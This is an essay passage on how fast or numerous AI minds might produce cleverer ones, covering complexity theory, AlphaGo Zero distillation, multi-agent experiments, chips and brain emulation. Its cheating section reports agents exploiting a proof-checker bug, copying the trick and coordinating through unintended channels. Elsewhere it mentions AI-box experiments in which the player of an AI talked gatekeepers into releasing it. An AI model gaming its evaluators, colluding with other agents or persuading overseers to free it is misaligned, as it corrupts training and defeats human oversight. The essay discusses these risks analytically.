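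In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that brains can run any program that a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people could extend both with the same technology that made some other mind faster. If an ability such as love or mathematical insight needed special circuitry in the brain, he says, that circuitry would only be taking in signals and sending out others, so an artificial device that computed the right signals could do the same job. In another interview, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told the journalist John Horgan that no obstacle to creating knowledge is insurmountable except the laws of physics.

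If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence is not a separate form. Minds could be faster or more numerous than human minds, or have more memory, but none could grasp an idea that people can't grasp. Bostrom's claim would then be only that fast minds and numerous minds can build each other.

Even this smaller claim could matter a great deal in practice. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That is a speed-up of about 160 million times. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if nobody ever found a better way of thinking.

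Deutsch's view also allows for large differences between minds in practice. Patel asked whether the roughly one in five American adults who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy test could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could in principle, but that they might first need many other ideas from a scientific culture. Except in cases of brain damage, he attributed the difference to "software", meaning what a mind has learned or started out with. He even guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, which is much like Vinge's rewired dog. He and Vinge disagree about whether rewiring human brains could produce a comparable gain in ability.

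Readers of the online post objected that human memory is finite and that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so inborn ways of thinking might limit people permanently. They added that someone who does a calculation with pencil and paper may not understand the result. They also said that Deutsch's view is hard for humans to test, since nobody can give an example of an idea that no human can think of.

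A more precise objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Two machines that can compute the same things given unlimited time can still differ without limit in how much time and memory they need. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the gaps complexity theorists care about are usually so large that they count as differences in kind. For practical purposes, a mind that needs ten seconds to solve a problem is a different kind of mind from one that needs longer than the universe will last.

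Suppose one method of solving a problem takes *n*² steps and another takes 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem. For a problem of size 60, the first method takes 3,600 steps and the second takes about a billion billion. At one step per second, a mind using the first method finishes in an hour. A mind using the second needs about 37,000 years, even if it runs a million times faster. A quality superintelligence might be a mind that finds methods of the first kind where people know only methods of the second.

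Deutsch accepts that the amount of computation a problem requires matters. He told Patel that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he can reply that once anyone finds a better method, people can learn it. This would make the fast mind's task easier, because it might become much cleverer by learning methods, without building anything.

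The objection about computing time doesn't apply to problems for which every possible method is slow, because a clever mind is then no better off than a fast one. How far a cleverer mind could surpass human thinking therefore depends on how many important problems have good methods that people have not yet found. Complexity theory doesn't supply that number. A fast mind would also still have to find those methods, which might take an enormous search.

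### Designing a mind without understanding it

McGinn's argument about cognitive closure and Vinge's example of the dog both suggest that a builder has to understand a better mind before it can build one. The engineer Igor Aleksander, one of Chalmers's critics, explicitly argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. Chalmers answered that people could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory later by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, which would make knowledge of human minds unnecessary.

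Evolution produced human intelligence by variation and selection, without understanding or foresight. Chalmers concludes that people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

One of two difficulties with this conclusion, raised by the researcher Carl Shulman and Bostrom in their commentary, is that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. However rare such luck is, any creature that asks about it must live where it happened, so the existence of people is little evidence about the odds. Intelligence evolved fairly separately in octopuses, which is some evidence that luck was not the main cause. Chalmers took the exchange seriously enough to give the argument from evolution only a secondary role.

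The other difficulty is the size of the search. Evolution worked on vast populations for hundreds of millions of years. A fast mind could plan a search quickly, but it would still need computers to run and test each candidate, and thinking faster would not give it more of them. It would have to make up the difference by searching more cleverly than evolution did.

Machine training is better evidence, because it shows what human designers can already do. AlphaGo's makers wrote a learning procedure and a way of scoring games, and training produced the strategy that beat Lee Sedol. People make modern language models in much the same way. Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, complains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that people understand very little about how the most advanced AI systems work. This is alarming for safety, but it also shows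 that people can build things they don't understand, so a designer might be unable to understand the theory of a better mind and still build one.

In 1993, Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters."

A designer who works by search still has to understand what to vary, how to run the candidates and how to score them. A dog couldn't understand this however fast it thought, but people already do such searches routinely. It is harder to say whether people have used search to make a better *kind* of mind, because fast, parallel work might explain much of what today's systems achieve.

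### How a builder could tell that it had succeeded

To search for a cleverer mind, a fast mind would need a way to score candidates, so it would have to recognise cleverness greater than its own. Some researchers have used Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to argue that nobody can do this reliably. The theorem concerns which outputs programs give for which inputs. If some programs have a particular feature of this behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the feature. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent.

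Fox disputes this. Rice's theorem covers only features that depend entirely on inputs and outputs, and he thinks that intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT gave exactly the same answers but took a year over each one, people would probably consider it less intelligent. Two programs with identical outputs could then differ in intelligence, so the theorem would not apply. Some features the theorem doesn't cover are easy to decide, such as how many internal states a machine has, but Fox does not show that intelligence is one of them. He concludes that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence precisely.

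For a builder, it matters more that the theorem is about *every* program. Fox emphasises that it doesn't rule out a verdict on a particular one. A fast mind would have a limited number of candidates to judge, and it would have chosen how to make them. It also wouldn't need a proof that one of them was cleverer. Programmers have no general procedure for deciding whether a program will ever stop running, but they still learn a great deal about their own programs by testing them.

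Testing can reveal abilities that the tester lacks, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) illustrates this with a conference that has 400 philosophers but rooms for only 100, where certain pairs refuse to stay in the same building. There are about 10⁹⁶ possible guest lists, far too many to try even for a mind running a million times faster than a person. But anyone can check a proposed list by looking at its 4,950 pairs. A builder could give candidate minds many large problems of this sort and keep the one that solved the most. It could also test them on mathematical proofs and on scientific theories that predict the results of experiments, even if it can't follow the reasoning behind them.

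Some qualities are much harder to test. A human-quality judge might not recognise a novel or a political strategy that was better than anything people had produced, or might prefer a worse one that was easier to like. A clever candidate could also influence its judge. Fox cites five experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried, using only text, to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He succeeded in three. A fast-thinking judge would have far longer than those gatekeepers to consider each reply, but the candidate would be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

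A fast mind that chose its successor by counting correct proofs might end up with a superb mathematician whose political advice was no better than its predecessor's. The successor might still count as a quality superintelligence if its mathematical talent were useful enough. It could then help design the next mind, but political advice would remain hard to judge until one of these minds found a better test.

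## Turning fast or numerous minds into a better one

A fast mind has plenty of time to think and a collective has plenty of workers, but neither makes any single mind cleverer. To get a quality superintelligence from speed or numbers, a builder has to use the extra thinking to make a lasting improvement in how some mind thinks.

Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms by which AI systems could improve their successors, and compare each to a way in which people became more capable:

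- Genetic improvement changes the design of a system, including its code, its training method and the chips it runs on.
- Memetic improvement works like culture. It adds reusable results of earlier thinking, such as proofs, software tools and training data.
- Cooperative improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialists work more efficiently, and the group can invest what it saves in growing and specialising further.

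Human genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation account for most of what people have gained in recent history. Even with all the books he wanted, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food. A fast mind or a large group of minds could use both culture and cooperation without understanding how a better mind would work.

### Thinking for longer

A mind running at a million times human speed would experience a one-hour experiment as a 114-year wait. It would therefore have to spend most of its time on problems that need no new observations, such as mathematics or the theory of learning.

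Bostrom warns that a human-like mind might fall into a rut or fill its memory. A mind that starts a project from a mistaken assumption may be no closer to noticing it after two hundred years than after twenty. Digital minds have a remedy, because anyone who runs one can back it up, pause it and start new copies. A stale emulation could write up its results and hand them to a fresh copy of its younger self. The copy would have an open mind and plenty of free memory, but it would know only as much about the later work as its predecessor had thought to write down.

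Over many such handovers, the emulation would build up a library. A physics student today can solve problems that Newton could not, thanks to inherited knowledge rather than a better brain. The library might eventually contain the design of a better mind, but until someone built that mind, the readers would think the same way as before.

Genewein and colleagues discuss another doubt, called the abstraction barrier, which they credit to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. An AI that learns mainly from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. They imagine training a modern language model on the usual amount of text, but with its science limited to what was known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

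The example combines two problems, since the model would lack later observations as well as later concepts. People started from the same place and reached general relativity, though it took centuries of work and many experiments. An emulated human would presumably keep the human ability to form concepts, so the barrier is a bigger worry for language models than for emulations.

Language models usually do better if they reason at length before answering, but Genewein and colleagues observe that the performance of today's models levels off fairly soon as they use more computation on an answer. If a model stops making progress after a day of thinking, it gains nothing from thinking for longer.

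### Search followed by distillation

Distillation makes the results of long thinking permanent, by training a model to give at once the answers that a slower process found. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go. At its centre was a neural network that looked at a position, gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. The network began with random settings and never saw a human game. It improved through a loop:

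1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network's estimates to decide which lines to explore.
2. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses, because it has looked at where they lead.
3. The game ends, and the rules of Go settle who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its forecasts closer to the actual result.
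5. The improved network guides a stronger search, and the loop starts again.

David Silver and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. After 40 days of training, the full program was rated 5,185, and the bare network, which played its first choice without search, was rated 3,055. An earlier version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144. The loop had therefore taken a network from random moves to nearly the strength of a complete program that could beat a professional.

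This is a better single system, although the network's design stayed the same throughout. Search still added 2,130 Elo points to the finished network. If the Elo formula holds for a gap that large, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, so a great deal of what search could find never became part of the network.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training can replace search. Jones used a similar loop to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and then varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times more computation in training made up for about fifteen times less computation in search. A program that needed to search 225 positions could play equally well by searching only one after a hundred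 times more training. Training is done once, while search is repeated on every move, so the exchange is worthwhile only for a system that will make many moves.

Jones also found that playing strength rose smoothly with computation, without the sudden jumps that might have indicated a key insight. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. The win rate would be the same if each player got a number of random draws proportional to its computation and the highest number won. Jones says this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, better play at Hex comes from having more strategies to choose from, and a difference in quality there looks rather like a difference in quantity.

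These results are old and come from games with fixed rules and a clear winner. For language models, the nearest equivalent is training on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score further, to 86.7%. As in Go, training greatly improved the single system, and extra computation when answering still helped.

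It is less clear whether the training extends what a language model can do. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did much better than the original models on a first attempt, but with enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many. Training seemed mainly to make the models quicker to find answers they could already reach. The models were much smaller than today's leading systems, and AlphaGo Zero did go far beyond its starting point, though over a very large number of rounds. A fast mind that distilled its own thinking only once might end up with a quicker version of itself.

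*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares ways of using more tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in competitive programming. Training lengthened a model's reasoning from about 20,000 to 60,000 tokens per problem, and further work while answering raised the total to as much as 7.6 million. Repeatedly checking and refining one answer beat producing many answers in parallel at every token budget. At 160,000 tokens, refining scored about 0.49 and the parallel method about 0.45. The parallel method took less time, and a combination of the two did best. This supports the argument in *Superintelligence 5* that one fast mind should be able to match a comparable group, at least where the total amount of thinking is the same.

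Genewein and colleagues point out that training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it stop improving or even get worse. They think this training is more likely to work if search or some other extra effort improves the output first. Go has the further advantage that every game ends with a reliable verdict, whereas there is no such verdict for ideas about politics or the design of minds.

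### Splitting problems into parts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a loop that uses a group instead of a search. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives each to a copy of an AI model. To judge a drug trial, the person might ask one copy to check the statistics and another to summarise earlier trials. The person combines the answers, and training teaches the model to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the helpers are copies of the improved model, so each can handle questions that previously required a team.

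If every question splits into ten parts and the training loses nothing, after three rounds the model immediately gives an answer that would have taken a thousand of the original helpers. In practice, errors can build up just as quickly. If an answer depends on ten parts and each part is right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right only about 60% of the time, and the next round builds on those answers. The method therefore relies on someone catching mistakes along the way.

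Christiano and two co-authors tested the idea in 2018 on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The model learned to solve whole problems from examples of how to split them up. This route has therefore also produced better single systems, though only on problems that people already know how to split up. Bostrom suspects that some problems can't be split up at all.

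Ought, a research non-profit, tried splitting harder problems among people. In its relay programming trials, each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it to someone new, who had only the code and some notes. Some of the relays succeeded, but Ought treated the trials as exploratory. Even complete success would have shown only that a chain of people can do what one person does with more time. To build a better mind, a crowd might need to solve problems that none of its members could solve in any amount of time.

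Similarly, AI developers now split work because a language model can handle only so much text at once before its performance drops. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, in which several AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) research a question together. The group uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Dividing the work lets the system use more tokens than a single model could handle at once.

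### Closer integration

Bostrom suggests that the inhabitants of MegaEarth might integrate until they formed one mind, which would be the most direct route from a collective to a quality superintelligence. He doesn't describe the steps, and human organisations are not an encouraging precedent. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields tend to be slower than the people in them. An employee of a large shop can react to a thief as quickly as anyone else, but any thinking the company did about theft happened months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

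AI systems could integrate much more closely than people can. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove the need for most layers of management. Identical models can also share the raw signals they learn from. In principle, thousands of copies could each work on a different problem while a training process merged what they learned into one set of parameters that they all use.

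Such a merger would produce a better single system, and testing one copy outside the group would check this. The improvement is in the mind itself if that copy still has the abilities the whole group acquired, and in the organisation if the copy is no better than before.

Most groups of AI agents today would fail this test, because each agent has to compress what it knows into a few written paragraphs for the others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting overhead a "coordination tax".

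### How groups of AI agents perform

Kim and colleagues measured this in 260 experiments on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked without contact and a final step combined their results. In centralised groups, one agent handed out the work and checked it. Decentralised groups debated among themselves, and hybrid groups combined a central agent with some direct discussion between agents. Groups and single agents had similar total budgets, so a single agent could take more steps than any member of a group.

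| Task | Worst group, compared with one agent | Best group, compared with one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Routine office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft environment | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 for one agent to 0.631 for a centralised group, because agents could examine regulatory filings and other sources at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, later steps depended on earlier ones. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. The group used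 much of its budget on messages.

Adding agents also tended to worsen results on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times, but these figures measure wasted work. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six sets had only 20 tasks for each experiment. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the contrast between tasks that split easily and tasks that don't.

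That contrast follows from simple arithmetic. *SquidAgent* (2026) states the rule that splitting a job saves time only if the slowest part plus the time spent on coordination is shorter than doing all the parts in turn. Three parts that take 10, 10 and 40 minutes need an hour in sequence and at least 40 minutes in parallel, however many agents are available. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) extends this to whole projects by drawing them as networks of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Chai's simulations score a group by the share of steps it completes and by the value of the best step it reaches. The second score is the one that matters for designing a better mind, because one good design is worth more than a thousand mediocre ones.

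In *Swarm Scaling* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the trade-off between time and tokens (main results quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). A group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, but could in theory finish in half the time. In Ord's formula, *n* agents are worth one agent with *n*^λ times the tokens, where λ (lambda) is below 1. The four-agent example implies that λ is about 0.5. Over a range of cases, Ord finds that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens, so λ lies between about 0.5 and 0.7.

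Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. Based on the experiments on groups of agents, he argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents increase speed but help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

The two views are compatible. Ord's formula treats extra agents as extra tokens for a single agent, which may itself gain little from them. If an agent needs a hundred times more tokens to solve slightly harder problems, then at λ = 0.5 a group needs ten thousand times more agents to solve them in the same time. Larger groups also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight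 agents, and total use kept growing after that.

Better organisation can help even when the agents stay the same. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) organised language-model agents as a market. Each agent was a set of instructions to the same underlying model, and most could do only part of a task. At every step, the agents that judged themselves suited to the situation bid in an auction to act next. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, so an agent made money by leaving the task in a state that others would pay to take over. Agents that ran out of money were removed, and rich ones produced modified copies of themselves.

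On a set of mathematics problems, this raised a small model's score from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, and to 57.0% in the best run. The average was below the 51.9% that the same model scored when working alone without restrictions. Much of the gain came from recovering abilities the model had before Qi and colleagues restricted each agent to short answers. The market did better on a task that involved reducing the cost of moving data between computers, where its average cost was 673, against 930 for a method that improves programs by artificial evolution.

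The underlying model did not change in these experiments, so the market improved the group without making any member more capable. The agents differed only in their instructions, so they did not specialise as human experts do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero, is about how agents should hand work to one another. Genewein and colleagues cite it for the hope that groups could outdo the sum of their members by giving each part of a problem to the agent best suited to it. They add that today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and that nobody yet knows how much real specialisation would help.

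Searching software for security flaws suits large numbers of agents very well, because large programs contain many separate flaws and finding one doesn't depend on finding the others. Anthropic had a team of agents search for flaws, review one another's findings and submit them to a separate agent for a final decision. Agents running its Claude Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws, and they kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. Anthropic also ran agents that worked independently, but directed them to a limited set of locations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed. Designing a better mind is probably harder to divide into independent tasks, though testing thousands of small changes to a training method might suit many agents too.

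### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result by a group of agents is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes the proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort took 10,000 agents and 88 hours, which comes to about a century of work for a single agent.

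We can use Ord's formula to estimate how much of that century was necessary. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, ten thousand agents accomplish about as much as one agent using 100 to 600 times the tokens, so a single agent might have needed between one and six years. This is a very large extrapolation, and it assumes that one agent could keep track of such a long project. It does show how a group could save years and still waste most of its effort.

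The run is some evidence against the view that groups of agents cannot solve harder problems. But OpenAI used an internal model, and without a comparison with one agent running for longer, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the number of agents. The source of the central idea is also uncertain. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) was among the first reports on the dispute that followed. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in its coding tool, Codex.

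The run would not have made any of the 10,000 agents better at mathematics unless OpenAI then trained the model on what the group had found. That training would follow the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, with the group of agents in place of the search and Lean in place of the rules of Go. One proof would add very little to a model's training, but Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI has also generated hundreds of mathematical papers in a single batch, many with Lean versions. In mathematics, then, the components of a method for turning many agents into better ones already exist.

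### Cheating and the evaluation problem

Such a loop rewards whatever passes the check, including ways of fooling it. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents attended a simulated mathematics conference and tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly adopted the trick for problems they had been unable to solve. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

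Genewein and colleagues doubt that such incidents are isolated. They report that when standard approaches fail, groups of agents have regularly started to coordinate, sometimes through unintended communication channels, and look for other ways to satisfy an automated evaluator. An evaluator built to judge the behaviour its designers expect can miss behaviour they did not foresee. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheaters or alert the experimenters. Genewein and colleagues add that such AI referees would have to withstand collusion and persuasion by other agents.

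Cheating does limited harm if people only want one result from a group, because they can examine that result closely. It is more dangerous in a loop that trains the next model on everything the group got past the checker. The new model might learn to exploit the checker from the start, and its scores would rise as if it were getting smarter. Large groups make this more likely, since only one member has to find a flaw in the checker.

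Genewein and colleagues treat this as part of what they call the Evaluation Problem. A system that keeps improving needs a score that is quick to compute, hard to cheat and still meaningful when the answers are better than any human could give. The score also has to measure general ability, which a collection of tests for separate skills may fail to do. They consider this problem one of the most plausible reasons self-improvement might stall.

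As AI systems master existing tests, other systems could write new ones just as fast, for example by competing to set problems that their opponents can't solve. This works only if the system setting a problem has the right answer. Alternatively, builders could judge systems by their progress towards an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery. But discoveries are rare and experiments take time, so even a mind running a million times faster than a person might have to wait years to find out whether its latest design was an improvement.

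## Building copies, faster hardware and brain emulations

A clever mind has an easier task building a large group of minds or a fast mind than either of those has building a clever one, because the clever mind doesn't have to invent a new way of thinking. It mostly needs more or better hardware, and time to get it. Brain emulation is the exception, because it would take a great many microscopes and some science that nobody has worked out yet.

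### From one mind to many

Copying a digital mind takes only a spare computer of the right kind. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy keeps the original's memories, so nobody has to raise or educate it.

The hardware that trained a model can usually run many copies of it at once. As a rule of thumb, training on one token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months. In the next three months, the same machines could in principle generate 45 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 80,000 copies running continuously at 70 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Even so, a developer that produced a quality superintelligence this way might have a collective superintelligence within days.

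If the first clever system needed all the available hardware, for example because it searched for a long time before every answer, copying it would have to wait for cheaper computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, the world could run ten billion copies for every one it can run today. They caution that more advanced models may each need much more computation, and that developers may use much of the new hardware for research or simulations.

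Copies begin to differ as soon as they do different things, so a group also needs a way to share what its members learn. In the list that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. But a billion copies accumulate about 114,000 years of experience in an hour. Storing all of it may be possible, but no copy could think about more than a tiny part, so something would have to select what to share.

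Genewein and colleagues suggest a more practical version, in which one copy trains on a large store of recorded experience until it becomes a specialist, and its owner then starts as many copies of it as there is work for. They note that an agent can learn less from watching another agent's decisions than from making its own. For instance, a model trained on hospital records may learn that patients who received a drug died more often, but not that doctors gave the drug to those who looked most ill.

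Someone also has to organise the copies, though a superintelligent system would probably design such an organisation better than people could. Groups of agents often do worse than a single agent when a task doesn't divide easily, and identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so they are poor at checking one another's work.

### Running one mind faster

Running more copies of a model doesn't make any one copy think faster. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, occupies 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3.5 terabytes a second can read them 50 times a second, which limits a single line of reasoning to about 50 tokens a second. But each reading can advance dozens of separate conversations at once, so adding copies takes little extra hardware, up to a point.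 Speeding up a single copy requires faster memory or many chips working closely together.

Engineers have found some ways to use parallel work to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it would have generated itself. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that this made generation two to three times faster without changing the results. Each extra token predicted helps less than the one before, because a wrong token means that all those after it are discarded.

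Specialised chips can run models even faster. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate and keeps a model's parameters in memory on the chip. In May 2025, it reported more than 2,500 tokens a second from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while Nvidia reported about 1,000 from the same model on its own hardware. Leading models at the time usually produced between 50 and 200. In February 2026, OpenAI released a small coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

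A person speaking at an ordinary pace produces a little over three tokens a second, so 2,500 tokens a second is about 750 times as fast as speech. This probably overstates the difference in thinking speed, because people think a lot between words and a model may need thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in a sentence.

The speed of light also limits how fast a mind of a given size can run, but not how many minds can run at once. Bostrom compares the fastest nerve signals, at about 120 metres a second, with light, at 300 million. He asks how large a brain can be if a signal has to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A mind running a million times faster would need the same round trip in 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres, so no two parts could be more than 1.5 metres apart. At a thousand times human speed, they could be up to 1.5 kilometres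 apart. A very fast mind would therefore have to be small and get rid of its heat from a small space, whereas separate minds could run on different continents.

### Chips and factories

A builder that wants much faster minds will probably need new chips. Engineers first decide what a chip has to do and describe its logic in code. They simulate the design to find mistakes, lay out billions of transistors and wires, and send the finished pattern to a factory. This design work typically takes two or three years for an advanced chip. The factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers in more than a thousand steps, which takes about three months. Packaging and testing add several weeks. If the first chips have a serious fault, the engineers have to go back to an earlier stage. Simpler designs can take less time. Google had its first AI chip in its data centres 15 months after starting the project.

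A new factory takes longer. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Such plants also need machines from a handful of suppliers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns, so anyone who wanted to build dozens of factories quickly would first have to help ASML expand.

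A clever AI might cut chip design to days or weeks, since most of the work happens on computers. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already found improvements to circuits in production chips. More thinking would not speed up the thousand steps of making a wafer, although the AI might invent a process with fewer steps.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI, each with its own delay. It also estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

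| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Possible increase in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using finished models | About three months to train a leading model | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Weeks to start printing a new design, about a year to match the existing stock | A further million times |
| Chip production | The quantity of chips | Years to build a factory | A further 100,000 times, and far more with solar power from space |

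The one-year figure comes from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which has doubled about every 12 months. At that rate, factories need a year to make as many chips as they made in all previous years. A developer could equip one large training run sooner by giving it a bigger share of the new chips. Changes to a finished model, such as fine-tuning, take much less than three months. Davidson and colleagues add that all these delays might shrink as AI improves the technology.

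The loops correspond loosely to Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Better software mostly gives cleverer minds, better chips can make a single mind faster, and more chips of the same kind allow more minds or a larger training run. Software improvements have the shortest delays, even though they need the most original thought. Running many more minds takes hardly any new ideas but may be delayed by construction.

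Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can watch their own researchers and collect the data they need. In the chip industry, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and testing a new process requires physical experiments. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots. Once robots can build everything that goes into more robots, doubling their number doubles how many they can build in a given time, unless raw materials become scarce. Davidson and colleagues think this feedback loop has about an 80% chance of speeding up over time by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war.

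### Emulating a brain

A sufficiently general AI on fast hardware would also count as a speed superintelligence, so building one doesn't require emulating a brain. A clever AI could produce one by distilling human-level abilities into a small model that runs quickly. Today's models beat people in many areas but are not yet general enough. If one becomes general enough, superintelligent systems might be able to build one another even if brain emulation never works.

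Emulation still matters because it shows what happens when a step depends on instruments. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary can simulate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain, so it would find the memory or report that it was missing.

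The table shows how far researchers have got with three species.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons in the brain | About 140,000 | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Image data at a resolution of 10 nanometres | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) |
| Largest detailed image of the wiring | Whole brain and nerve cord | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | A cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |
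| Human checking of the result | Complete | About 1,700 of roughly 120,000 neurons | 104 of roughly 16,000 cells in the first release |
| Simulation | Whole brain, with simple neurons | Parts of the cortex | 86 billion simple neurons, with wiring estimated from brain scans |

To preserve and image a brain, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, stain it and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, which they photograph with electron microscopes. This destroys the brain. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, may pass through 50,000 sections in one millimetre, so losing a few sections can interrupt the traces of many axons.

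Twenty of the fastest microscopes, each with 91 electron beams, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is more than two thousand times larger, so imaging one within ten years would take about 30,000 microscopes at current speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of microscope time at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. The total would be between $2.6 trillion and $13 trillion, so it would make sense to look for a better microscope first.

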